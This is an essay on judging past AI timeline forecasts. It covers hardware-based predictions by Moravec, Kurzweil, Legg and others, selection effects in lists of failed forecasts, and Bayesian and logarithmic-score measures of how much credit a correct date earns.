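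For forecasts based on hardware, AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* is more useful than the MIRI dataset. It contains 21 analyses published up to 2015, each with a claim about timing and a substantial argument for it. Thirteen rely largely on the growth of computing power, including two by Moravec and one by Kurzweil. The table gives the other ten, along with a forecast by Alan Turing that is not on the list.

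| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Date | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Machine fools 30 per cent of judges in a short text conversation | 2000 | Wrong |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | Wrong |
| David Waltz | 1988 | Human-level AI, twenty years after the hardware | About 2037 | Not yet due |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | By 2023 | Wrong |
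| Dani Eder | 1993 | Singularity | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Wrong |
| Nick Bostrom | 1997 | Superintelligence | By 2033 | Not yet due |
| Nick Bostrom | 2000 | Human-level AI | Before 2050 | Not yet due |
| Marcus Hutter | 2012 | Human-level AI | Not much later than the 2030s | Not yet due |
| Kevin Drum | 2013 | Human-level AI | About 2040 | Not yet due |
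| Richard Sutton | 2015 | Human-level AI, 50 per cent | By 2040 | Not yet due |

Turing only loosely fits the definition of a hardware-based forecaster. In 1950 he estimated how much memory a computer would need to play his imitation game, now called the Turing test, and expected programmers to make one play it well in about fifty years. Computers had enough memory long before 2000, but no program could then play as well as he had predicted. In five-minute conversations published in 2025, about 25 years after his target date, GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators far more often than the 30 per cent of the time he had forecast.

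Very few people mention Waltz, although he used much the same method as Moravec in the same year. He expected hardware to reach human level in 2017 and thought that AI might take another twenty years, until about 2037. If human-level AI arrives in 2033 or later, that date will be closer than the 2028 for which people praise Moravec.

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity. In a 1993 essay, he wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, which looks like a miss. He also wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended. Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, also hedged. He argued that superintelligence was plausible in the first third of the century, then said in 2008 that he did not think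 the probability was more than half.

Yudkowsky derived his date from a hardware trend and a simple model of computers that speed up their own improvement. He has since become a well-known critic of this kind of forecast. Armstrong and Sotala also criticized such forecasts, which they called "Moore's law hence AI". Like McCarthy, they objected that AI might need new ideas, and added that forecasters often do not try to show otherwise. Waltz and Sutton did allow for this difficulty. Waltz added two decades for the software, and Sutton, a leading researcher on machines that learn by trial and error, gave the software an even chance of arriving within ten years of the hardware.

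Of the thirteen hardware-based analyses on the list, only Kurzweil's gives a year from 2026 to 2032. That is 8 per cent, slightly below the estimate for the whole pool. Adding *Mind Children*, which AI Impacts mentions only in passing and which gives 2028, makes two out of fourteen. The list attributes Legg's forecast to progress in neuroscience and AI, but Legg has since said that the growth of computing power and data persuaded him. Counting him too makes three out of fifteen, or 20 per cent. This last figure is probably too high, since the only reason for adding these two forecasts is that people now praise them.

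The width of the window matters even more. Allowing five years either side of 2029 makes Bostrom's 2033 a hit and raises the count to four out of fifteen. Allowing eight years adds Yudkowsky, Vinge, Eder and Waltz, so that more than half of the hardware-based forecasts are hits. The chance rate for this method is therefore somewhere between 8 and 20 per cent if three years are allowed, and about 50 per cent if eight are. Because there are so few forecasts, a single one moves the result by seven or eight percentage points.

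### Early forecasts on other grounds

Several of the best-known failed forecasts do not belong in this count because they were not extrapolations from hardware. Good's statement in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century was his own judgement. He had also guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, and in 1962 he guessed 1978. He did not connect his date with the cost and speed of electronic components and the number of neurons in the brain until 1970, and even then he thought a good understanding of language might do instead.

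Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". He also wasn't relying on hardware. People usually date the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser traced it to a 1960 essay. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, since Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving machinery. That is weak evidence, because people have a comparative advantage in the jobs where machines' lead is smallest, and so could keep some work even if machines were better at everything.

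In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also misspelt the name of the robot it was about and called Turing "Ronald", which gives some reason to doubt the quotation. But Minsky was certainly optimistic, since he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

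### Shared sources and favourite horizons

The forecasters in the pool read one another, so their dates are not independent. Many of the 1990s futurists discussed the singularity on the same mailing lists. Yudkowsky was a regular on one of them and co-founded the institute that paid for the dataset. Legg took his view partly from Kurzweil and wrote his doctorate under Hutter. In a companion study on AI timelines, Muehlhauser notes that the extrapolations of Moravec and Kurzweil had been widely known for years and may have strongly influenced what experts said later. If ten people borrow Kurzweil's date, they will all be right or all be wrong, so the pool contains fewer independent guesses than it appears to.

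Forecasters also often predict that human-level AI is about twenty years away. Of the 95 forecasts in the original dataset, 34 put it between 16 and 25 years after the date of writing. A cynical explanation is that forecasters choose a date near enough to make their work seem important but far enough away to avoid embarrassment. Muehlhauser suggests a more innocent explanation, that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may feel that less than ten years is too soon and that more than fifty would be overconfident.

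Little evidence supports another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts, and only twelve of those predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In the edited dataset, the forecaster's age has almost no correlation with the predicted time to AI.

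Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts look just like those of everyone else, rested on a misread spreadsheet column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. It does not affect the total of 34, which includes both groups.

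Armstrong redid the analysis with proper groups and found clear differences. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54 per cent of forecasts were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers. AI Impacts found a similar gap in forecasts made since 2000, with median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers, 2030 for futurists and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups are tiny, with only six futurists, but the results suggest that a date around 2030 was ordinary in Legg and Kurzweil's circles and rather bold in a university computer science department.

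Because of these habits, the chance rate depends on when a forecaster was writing. In 2009, when Legg published his distribution, the years 2026 to 2032 were 17 to 23 years away, well inside the favourite range. If the 34 forecasts are spread evenly over that range, each year has 3.6 per cent of the total, so someone who followed these habits in 2009 had about a 25 per cent chance of naming a year in the window. Comparing Legg with such a forecaster is a little unfair, since he had already been predicting 2025 for a decade.

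When Kurzweil settled on 2029 in 1999, it was 30 years away, exactly the median distance in the edited dataset. Moravec wrote of 40 years in 1988, which gave 2028. The customary distance would have given a date between 2004 and 2013, so he did not get 2028 by following custom.

### Forecasts that cannot have failed yet

By 2012, the dates of 15 of the 95 forecasts had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala compared how many years ahead these failed forecasts had placed human-level AI with the same figures for the whole set, and found the two patterns strikingly similar. They concluded that recent forecasters were probably making the same errors as those who had failed.

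AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this inference suffers from a selection effect. A fifty-year forecast takes forty years longer to fail than a ten-year forecast made on the same date, so short forecasts are overrepresented among the failures known at any given time.

Suppose, for example, that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of these nine forecasts have failed: all three of the ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed forecasts predict shorter waits on average than all nine do, although the mix of predictions was the same each year. A new group forecasting in 2010 could give all the forecasts made since 1980 the same 3:2:1 proportions as the failures if six people said ten years, three said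 twenty and nobody said thirty, a mix quite unlike that of any earlier group.

The resemblance between the failed forecasts and the whole set therefore suggests that later forecasters behaved differently from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded. Comparing earlier and later forecasts directly is more informative. AI Impacts found that the time between a forecast and its predicted date is spread similarly for forecasts made before and after 2000. The six forecasts from before 1980 are the exception, as all of them gave less than the median of 30 years. If half of all forecasts fall below the median, all six would do so by chance one time in 64.

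People kept saying "in thirty years" as the decades went by, and they could have done so without being inconsistent. Someone who believes that AI has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before, will always think that the date by which its arrival becomes more likely than not is about 23 years away. They would give the same answer in 1980 and in 2000.

In 2026, the same selection effect makes it seem as if forecasters always predict human-level AI too early. Forecasts for earlier years have failed on most definitions of it, and forecasts for later years have not yet been tested. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, roughly half of the MIRI pool will have predicted it too late, but none of those forecasters appears on a list of failures today.

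### What decides who is remembered?

Some forecasts were never recorded. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might come, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in the early 1960s that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". This was sensible, but it gave no date that people could later celebrate. The great majority of the experts' statements in the table *largest open collection quotes about ai* also give neither a date nor a probability.

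AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* estimates the size of two of these filters. Optimists are more likely to become AI experts, which may make the median forecast around two decades earlier in groups selected for optimism. Editors and authors are also more likely to publish early dates, which probably makes published forecasts earlier by less than another decade.

Occasionally, reviewers discourage dated forecasts before publication. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, recalls that journal reviewers advised him to remove his concrete dates because the dates might encourage governments to pursue AI. The article appeared in 2019 under a blander title, and he later posted a new version with 2030 in its title.

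Forecasters also have an incentive to be bold. Suppose ten of them compete for public attention, which goes to whoever names the right year and is split equally if several do. All ten think there is a 20 per cent chance that the year will be 2040 and a 5 per cent chance that it will be 2028. If nine name 2040, the tenth can expect 2 per cent of the attention by joining them (a tenth of it, one time in five), but 5 per cent by naming 2028 alone. The tenth forecaster therefore does better by naming the year that he or she thinks is four times less likely. A wrong forecast does little harm to the forecaster, because the public soon forgets it.

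There is no direct evidence that AI forecasters reason like this, and the clustering of their forecasts around 20 years ahead suggests that many prefer to stay with the crowd. But the public rewards bold forecasts in this way whatever the forecaster's motives. These rewards also seem to be associated with short-term overestimates. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review, found that recent predictions about 2025 were mostly overestimates, and noted that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect AI to be impressive.

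Forecasters are also more likely to be remembered if they are still alive. *New York* could send a journalist to see Moravec, but Waltz died in 2012 and Vinge in 2024. Being on a widely copied short list helps too. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* includes only five forecasters from before 2011: Turing, Simon, Good, Moravec and Kurzweil. It omits Waltz, Vinge, Eder and Bostrom's early papers. Its entry for Moravec gives 2010, citing Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, so a disputed reading of *Mind Children* now appears in a reference table as a plain date.

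Other lists collect failed forecasts. The online archive Boys Who Cried AI has 34 entries, of which 20 are closed, all listed as failures. These include Moravec's forecast for 2010, Vinge's for 2023 and the disputed Minsky quotation in *Life*. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, from 2026, is more careful. It notes that Minsky disputed the quotation, and it describes itself as a curated sample, not a census. Its main finding is that 22 of its 23 forecasters predicted dates that were too early. But it includes only forecasts whose deadlines had passed unmet by August 2026, and that rule would produce a similar result even if forecasters were too late as often as too early.

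State of AI Report's *Predictions* publishes every forecast its team has made, so readers can calculate the team's success rate. Of the 69 forecasts graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Nobody kept a similar record of the long-range forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s, so readers usually find them either in profiles of people who were right or in lists of people who were wrong.

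Legg appears in both. Boys Who Cried AI's *Shane Legg* gives the predicted arrival in his 2011 forecast as 2018 and classes the forecast as incorrect because the early end of his range passed without human-level AI. Keenable also lists him among the missed deadlines, but notes that he had given a probability and not a promise. Legg gave 90 per cent to a range that only started in 2018, which left at most 10 per cent for all the earlier and later years together. The archive therefore counts as his failure an outcome that he had considered at least 90 per cent likely.

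## How much evidence does one correct date supply?

Let *s* be the probability that a skilled forecaster scores a hit, and let *q* be the chance rate. The likelihood ratio of a hit is s/q. For example, if skilled forecasters score hits half the time and everyone else 15 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.5/0.15, or about 3.3.

How much a hit should raise the probability that a forecaster is skilled depends on how common skill is among forecasters. Suppose 50 of 1,000 forecasters are skilled, and about 25 of them score hits, along with about 142 of the other 950. Someone who knows only that a forecaster scored a hit should then raise the probability of skill from 5 per cent to about 15 per cent. At the same hit rates, if 200 of the 1,000 are skilled, 100 of them score hits along with 120 of the others, and the probability rises from 20 per cent to about 45 per cent.

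The general rule uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × s/q

Statisticians also measure evidence in *bits*. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, which is the evidence one correctly called coin toss gives that the caller is always right rather than guessing. A ratio of 3.3 is about 1.7 bits, so the hit in this example supplies slightly less evidence than two correct calls.

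### Chance rates from the pool

Counts of real forecasts give several possible values for q. The table uses a window of three years either side of 2029 and keeps s at 0.5.

| Group supplying the chance rate | q | s/q | Prior of 5% becomes | Prior of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-based analyses | 8% | 6.3 | 25% | 61% |
| The whole MIRI pool | 11% | 4.5 | 19% | 53% |
| Hardware-based analyses, plus *Mind Children* and Legg | 20% | 2.5 | 12% | 38% |
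| Someone writing in 2009 who followed custom | 25% | 2.0 | 10% | 33% |

The right comparison group is the one most like the forecaster. AI Impacts found that AGI researchers generally gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, so an AGI researcher deserves less credit than another AI researcher for naming a year near 2029.

The 11 per cent for the whole pool includes any hits by skilled forecasters, so it slightly overstates q. If 5 per cent of the pool were skilled, their hits would make up 2.5 of the 11 percentage points. The chance rate for everyone else would be about 9 per cent, and the ratio would rise from 4.5 to 5.6.

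This also limits how common skill can be. If 20 per cent of the pool were skilled, their hits would account for 10 of the 11 percentage points, and everyone else would be right by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. But a person who picked one of the next hundred years at random would land in a seven-year window 7 per cent of the time. A 20 per cent prior on skill is therefore hard to defend for an arbitrary member of the pool, though it may be reasonable for someone whose work was impressive for other reasons.

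A value of 0.5 for s is probably too high. Legg's 2009 figures don't fit a single curve exactly, but they imply that he gave the years 2026 to 2032 a probability of between 30 and 40 per cent. If s is a third for a forecaster like him, a hit has a ratio of 3 against the whole pool, but only about 1.3 against someone who followed custom in 2009.

### The most that a hit can show

The ratio s/q cannot exceed 1/q, because s is a probability and cannot exceed 1. With a chance rate of 11 per cent, the ratio is therefore at most about 9, or 3.2 bits. Even if skilled forecasters were always right, one hit would raise a 5 per cent prior that a forecaster is skilled to only about 32 per cent, because 11 per cent of unskilled forecasters would also be right by chance.

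Ten correct up-or-down share tips in a row can favour skill over chance by at most 1,024 to 1, or ten bits. An AI forecaster has only one event to put a date on, so they can't build up evidence this way.

To raise a 5 per cent prior that a forecaster is skilled above 50 per cent, a hit must be more than 19 times as likely from a skilled forecaster as by chance. If s is 0.5, the chance rate would have to be below 2.6 per cent. Two calendar years make up more than that share of the MIRI pool, so the forecaster would have to name the exact year, and skilled forecasters would have to be right about it half the time.

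An unusual date has a lower chance rate, which strengthens the evidence from Moravec's 2028 date. But crediting him for whichever of his five dates fits best means giving unskilled forecasters the same choice, which roughly triples their chance rate.

### Why a wider window usually weakens a hit

A wider window raises both s and q, but s is already fairly high and can't rise above 1. The next table shows this for a simple model in which forecasters' errors follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of five years for skilled forecasters and 26 years (about the spread of the MIRI pool) for unskilled ones.

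| Error allowed | s | q | s/q | Ceiling, 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 5% | 5.1 | 22 |
| 3 years | 52% | 11% | 4.8 | 9 |
| 5 years | 73% | 17% | 4.4 | 6 |
| 8 years | 91% | 26% | 3.6 | 4 |
| 15 years | 99.8% | 45% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 25 years | Almost 100% | 67% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Narrowing the window below three years hardly raises the ratio, because skilled forecasters also start to miss. In this model the ratio never exceeds 5.2 (26 divided by 5). With a fifteen-year window, almost every skilled forecaster scores a hit, but so do nearly half of the others.

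For hardware-based forecasts, the loss of evidence is greater than the table indicates because their dates cluster. About half fall within eight years of 2029, so if a hit means being within eight years, even a perfect forecaster's hit would supply only about one bit of evidence.

Skilled forecasters who make a consistent error are an exception. Suppose they always date the hardware correctly, but human-level AI always follows ten years later. With a three-year window they never score a hit, so a hit would be evidence against skill. With a fifteen-year window they always score one, and the ratio is 2.2, provided nobody chose the window after seeing the error.

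### Dates that have not arrived

The present value of a date that is still in the future is an average of two cases:

probability of skill now = r × (posterior after a hit) + (1 − r) × (posterior after a miss)

Here r is the probability one now gives to human-level AI arriving within the window. A miss has a likelihood ratio of (1 − s)/(1 − q), which is below 1 because skilled forecasters miss less often. With s at 0.5 and q at 11 per cent, a hit raises a prior of 5 per cent to 19 per cent, and a miss lowers it to about 3 per cent. The average depends on r:

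- r = 10 per cent: 4.5 per cent
- r = 40 per cent: 9 per cent
- r = 60 per cent: 13 per cent
- r = 90 per cent: 18 per cent

The break-even point is about 13 per cent, which is how often a forecaster drawn from this imagined pool would score a hit. If r is lower, a forecaster who named 2029 should have lost a little credit by now.

Estimates of r vary widely. Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median probability of 80 per cent that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, they gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039 and a median year of 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 20 per cent chance by 2039, and a lower one by 2032. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AGI had to outperform a professional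 at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

At the other end, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives two median dates for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Eli Lifland's was January 2035. Kokotajlo's date implies an r somewhat above one half, and Lifland's implies an r somewhat below it. By August, their timelines had become slightly shorter, according to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These newer forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so r should be lower for anyone who expects governments to slow it down.

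The higher values look more reasonable. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had predicted too little progress, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had predicted even less. The experts in the survey, for example, expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

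With an r of 60 per cent, the forecaster's probability of skill is 13 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if the hit were certain. Praise that treats the date as already correct is therefore somewhat excessive. The value of r must also come from evidence about AI itself. An admirer who expects human-level AI around 2029 because Kurzweil said so can't then use that expectation to confirm Kurzweil's skill.

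### Comparing probabilities

Forecasters who publish a probability distribution make this much easier, since they have already said how likely they think each window is. The usual measure is the *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 2, the difference between two forecasters' scores is in bits:

lead in bits = log₂(first forecaster's probability ÷ second forecaster's probability)

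Under this score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 50 per cent chance expects a score of −1 for saying so and −1.32 for claiming 80 per cent, because the higher claim gains less if the event happens than it loses if it doesn't.

Much of the argument about who foresaw the present AI boom concerns a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The report estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and its central date was around 2050. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the report's model gave a probability of less than 10 per cent to timelines as short as the current median.

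Suppose one forecaster gave a 50 per cent probability to human-level AI arriving by 2032, and Cotra's model gave it roughly 10 per cent. If it arrives by then, the forecaster leads by log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 2.3 bits. If it doesn't, the model leads by log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.8 bits. The 2.3-bit figure may be a little too low, because a developer who can afford to train such a system still has to train it, so the model's implied probability of arrival by 2032 was somewhat below 10 per cent.

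A friend of Cotra's made a similar estimate in a forum discussion. The friend guessed that Cotra would have given about 10 per cent to AGI arriving between 2025 and 2036, and that some of the people expecting it sooner might have said 40 per cent. If AGI arrives in that period, those people would be ahead of Cotra by "a couple bits", which the friend did not consider a massive advantage.

Others give the early believers far more credit. Oldenziel thinks Yudkowsky earned "a ton of Bayes points" for expecting AGI within our lifetimes long before neural networks took off. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that forecasts should be judged by their final accuracy, and that Yudkowsky's was much more accurate than Cotra's.

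Part of this disagreement is about whom to compare. Oldenziel means the academics who ridiculed or ignored the possibility. A forecaster who gave AGI within a few decades a 50 per cent chance would lead someone who gave it 1 per cent by 5.6 bits, a ratio of 50. Cotra took the possibility seriously, so the lead over her is much smaller. It still matters, because someone who had trusted both forecasts equally should now trust the better one five times as much.

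Early believers also lose credit for the probability they gave to years that have already passed. Legg's distribution gave human-level AI an 80 to 90 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2032, but more than half of that probability was for arrival before 2027. If human-level AI in his sense isn't here yet, he has roughly 25 per cent left for 2027 to 2032, against perhaps 7 per cent for Cotra's model. His lead over the model is then a little under two bits, compared with about three if the earlier years are included. However, he made his forecast eleven years before Cotra made hers, and with much less evidence.

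Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16 per cent, and Christiano put it at 8 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that year, which favours Yudkowsky by one bit of evidence, although both men had thought it unlikely. In the forum thread *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant recalled that a group of superforecasters had given the medal 1 per cent, which would put Yudkowsky four bits ahead of them. Another participant looked up the numbers and found at least 5 per cent, which reduces the lead to 1.7 bits or less.

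### Why medians exaggerate the difference

A median alone doesn't show how much probability a forecaster gave to AI arriving by any other date. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, a forecaster with a median of 2031 will look almost perfect and one with a median of 2050 will look eighteen years off, even though the second may well have given a substantial probability to arrival by 2032.

Suppose one person thinks AI has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, and another thinks 1.5 per cent. Their medians are 23 and 46 years away, because when the yearly chance is small, a modest change in it moves the median by decades. Despite this seemingly deep disagreement, they give 19 and 10 per cent to AI arriving within seven years, so its arrival in that time would favour the first person by less than one bit of evidence.

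Cotra's own alternatives make a similar point. As *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* sets out, she gave a best guess along with an aggressive and a conservative estimate:

| Cotra's estimate | Probability by 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 45% | 2040 |
| Best guess | 18% | 2050 |
| Conservative | 2% | 2090 |

If transformative AI arrives by 2036, that will supply 1.3 bits of evidence for the aggressive estimate over the best guess, and 3.2 bits for the best guess over the conservative estimate. The medians in the second pair are four times as far apart as those in the first, but the second comparison yields only about two and a half times as many bits.

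Readers also misjudge forecasts when they confuse a median with a most likely year. When the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the group's old most likely year with a newer figure based on median estimates, and so overstated how much its views had changed. The AI Futures Project also complains that some of them treated 2027 as a confident prediction, which it never was.

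### Dates with no spread

Kurzweil's 2029 date can't receive a logarithmic score as it stands. Taken literally, a single date gives 100 per cent to one year and nothing to any other, so the penalty would be infinite if AI arrived in 2030. Nobody means a date that way, so whoever scores it has to invent a spread. The next table shows how the lead in bits that 2029 would have over the MIRI pool changes with that choice, again treating each as a bell curve.

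| Standard deviation given to "2029" | AI arrives in 2029 | AI arrives in 2036 | AI arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | +3.7 | −5.1 | −18 |
| 5 years | +2.4 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 15 years | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.5 |

Once the outcome is known, an admirer can choose the top row if AI arrived in 2029 and the bottom row if it arrived in 2040, and a critic can do the reverse.

Bets give a little information about probabilities that forecasters left unstated. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor suggests that he thought success by the end of 2029 more likely than not, but it doesn't show how he would have divided the probability among the years. Yudkowsky's forecasts are even harder to score. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then might have "a fair chance" of living to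 see kindergarten. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* took the 2022 remark to imply a median of late 2028, and thought that if AI able to destroy humanity arrives after 2037, Yudkowsky's implied forecasts will have done worse than Cotra's explicit ones.

The defence of Yudkowsky's position in the same thread is that his reply to Cotra was mostly "I don't know", plus a judgement that her timelines were too long. That judgement was sensible, but it deserves little credit even if it proves correct, because her model already gave about a 50 per cent chance that AI would arrive before 2050. Even someone who was certain of that could score only one bit better than her model.

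Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, now months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at around 6 per cent. Redwood gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had been more precise. If the prediction fails, Redwood's forecast will beat Anthropic's by 0.9 bits if Anthropic meant a 50 per cent chance, and by 3.2 bits if it meant 90 per cent.

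## Does it matter that many others were guessing too?

When a predicted date comes true, each additional person who was guessing makes it weaker evidence that somebody foresaw the event. The number of other people guessing matters much less when judging whether a particular forecaster, such as Legg, foresaw it.

### Someone was right, or this person was right

Suppose that nobody has any skill, that each forecaster has a 15 per cent chance of a hit, and that they all guess independently. The probability that at least one of *n* forecasters scores a hit is

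1 − 0.85ⁿ

The probability of at least one hit is 80 per cent among ten unskilled forecasters and 96 per cent among twenty. If one of the ten is skilled, with a 50 per cent chance of a hit, the probability rises only to 88 per cent. Learning that someone in the group was right therefore has a likelihood ratio of just 1.1 in favour of the group containing a skilled forecaster. In a group of twenty the ratio is 1.02, which is practically no evidence.

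Now suppose the reader had Legg in mind beforehand and then learns that he was right. At the same hit rates, the likelihood ratio is 3.3, as in the previous section. The number of other people guessing doesn't change this ratio, because a thousand extra forecasters would not make Legg any more likely to be right if he were unskilled.

The 80 and 96 per cent figures hold only if the guesses are independent. AI forecasters borrowed from one another, so the true figure for any group of them is lower, though not below the 15 per cent for a single guess.

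### A pool of 100 forecasters

Hardly anybody had Legg in mind beforehand. Most people hear of a forecaster because of the hit, so it may seem that they can't use the ratio for a person named in advance. The earlier count of 1,000 forecasters, 50 of them skilled, shows that they can. Scaled down to a pool of 100, the average results are:

| | Skilled | Unskilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 2.5 | 14.25 | 16.75 |
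| Misses | 2.5 | 80.75 | 83.25 |
| All forecasters | 5 | 95 | 100 |

A journalist who picks one of the successful forecasters at random will find a skilled one with probability 2.5/16.75, or 15 per cent. Bayes' rule, the odds formula given earlier, leads to the same answer:

(5/95) × (0.5/0.15) = 0.175, or a probability of 15 per cent

The two calculations agree because they are the same. The prior (five skilled people for every 95 others) and the chance rate already account for the pool, and its size cancels out. The pool of 1,000 had ten times as many lucky hits and ten times as many skilled ones, so the answer was still 15 per cent.

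The 15 per cent probability of skill already accounts for the other guessers, because the calculation includes the 14 unskilled forecasters who were right by luck. It is easy to discount for them again by mistake. Someone may argue that, with 95 unskilled people guessing, one of them was almost bound to be right, and so replace the 15 per cent chance rate with something close to 100 per cent. The likelihood ratio then falls to 0.5, and the probability of skill to under 3 per cent. This would make a successful forecaster less likely to be skilled than an average member of the pool, but the table shows that successful forecasters are three times as likely to be.

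But we can't get the prior from the number of hits. If nobody in the pool were skilled, we would expect 15 hits instead of about 17, and luck alone commonly moves the total by three or four in either direction. Someone who believes that 5 per cent of forecasters are skilled needs some other reason. Oldenziel's dozens of failures are a reason to keep the prior low.

### When a further discount is due

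Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, uses an example to show when selection matters. Students' true ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their observed results add an equal amount of random noise. Colleges admit only students whose result is above 0. A professor who meets a student with a result of 1 should estimate the student's ability at 0.5, the same as if there had been no selection. A high-school teacher has to estimate the ability of all students, but may use only results above 0, as if every student resat the test until they scored above 0 and the school threw the earlier results away. For a student with a result of 1, the teacher should estimate an ability of just 0.10.

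A journalist who picks successful forecasters out of a crowd is in the professor's position, because the missing failures are other people's. Someone reading one forecaster's record is in the teacher's position if an admirer has removed that forecaster's own failures from it.

The share swindler's victim was also in the teacher's position, since every wrong tip in the mailing came from the same man. If 1,024 different tipsters had each sent out one run of ten tips, the one with a perfect run would deserve a lot of credit. All ten bits of evidence would count in that tipster's favour, which is enough to raise a prior of one in a thousand to about a half.

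The discount for hidden failures can be fairly large. Suppose a forecaster dated four different technologies and was right about one of them, and that skill would have helped equally with all four. Depending on what the reader knows, the likelihood ratio for skill is:

| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| One hit, with no idea that there were other forecasts | 3.3 |
| Four forecasts, of which an admirer would have shown any hit | 2.0 |
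| One hit and three misses | 0.7 |

The reader in the first row is mistaken. The reader in the second row correctly allows for selection by an admirer. The full record, in the last row, is weak evidence against skill.

A hit should also count for less if the window was chosen after the event. Suppose a forecast misses by eight years, and an admirer declares that close enough. In the bell-curve model of the previous section, a hit within eight years has a likelihood ratio of 3.6, meaning it is 3.6 times as likely from a skilled forecaster as from an unskilled one. But the admirer knows the exact error, and an error of exactly eight years has a ratio of only 1.5. The ratio is 5.1 for an error of one year, and beyond about nine years it falls below 1, which makes the error evidence against skill. Using the exact error avoids the problem because it requires no window.

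### Crediting a method

A method is different from a person, because everybody who used the method contributes to its record. Suppose that twelve people extrapolate hardware and three of them score hits. Assume that a sound method gives each user a 50 per cent chance of a hit, and that an unsound one gives 15 per cent. If the results are independent, the likelihood ratio for the method is

(0.5/0.15)³ × (0.5/0.85)⁹ = 37 × 0.0084 = 0.3

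So the record is evidence against the method by about three to one, even though each of the three hits alone favours it by 3.3 to one. A sound method would have produced about six hits and an unsound one about two, and three is closer to two. With a fourth hit, the record would have favoured the method by 1.8 to one.

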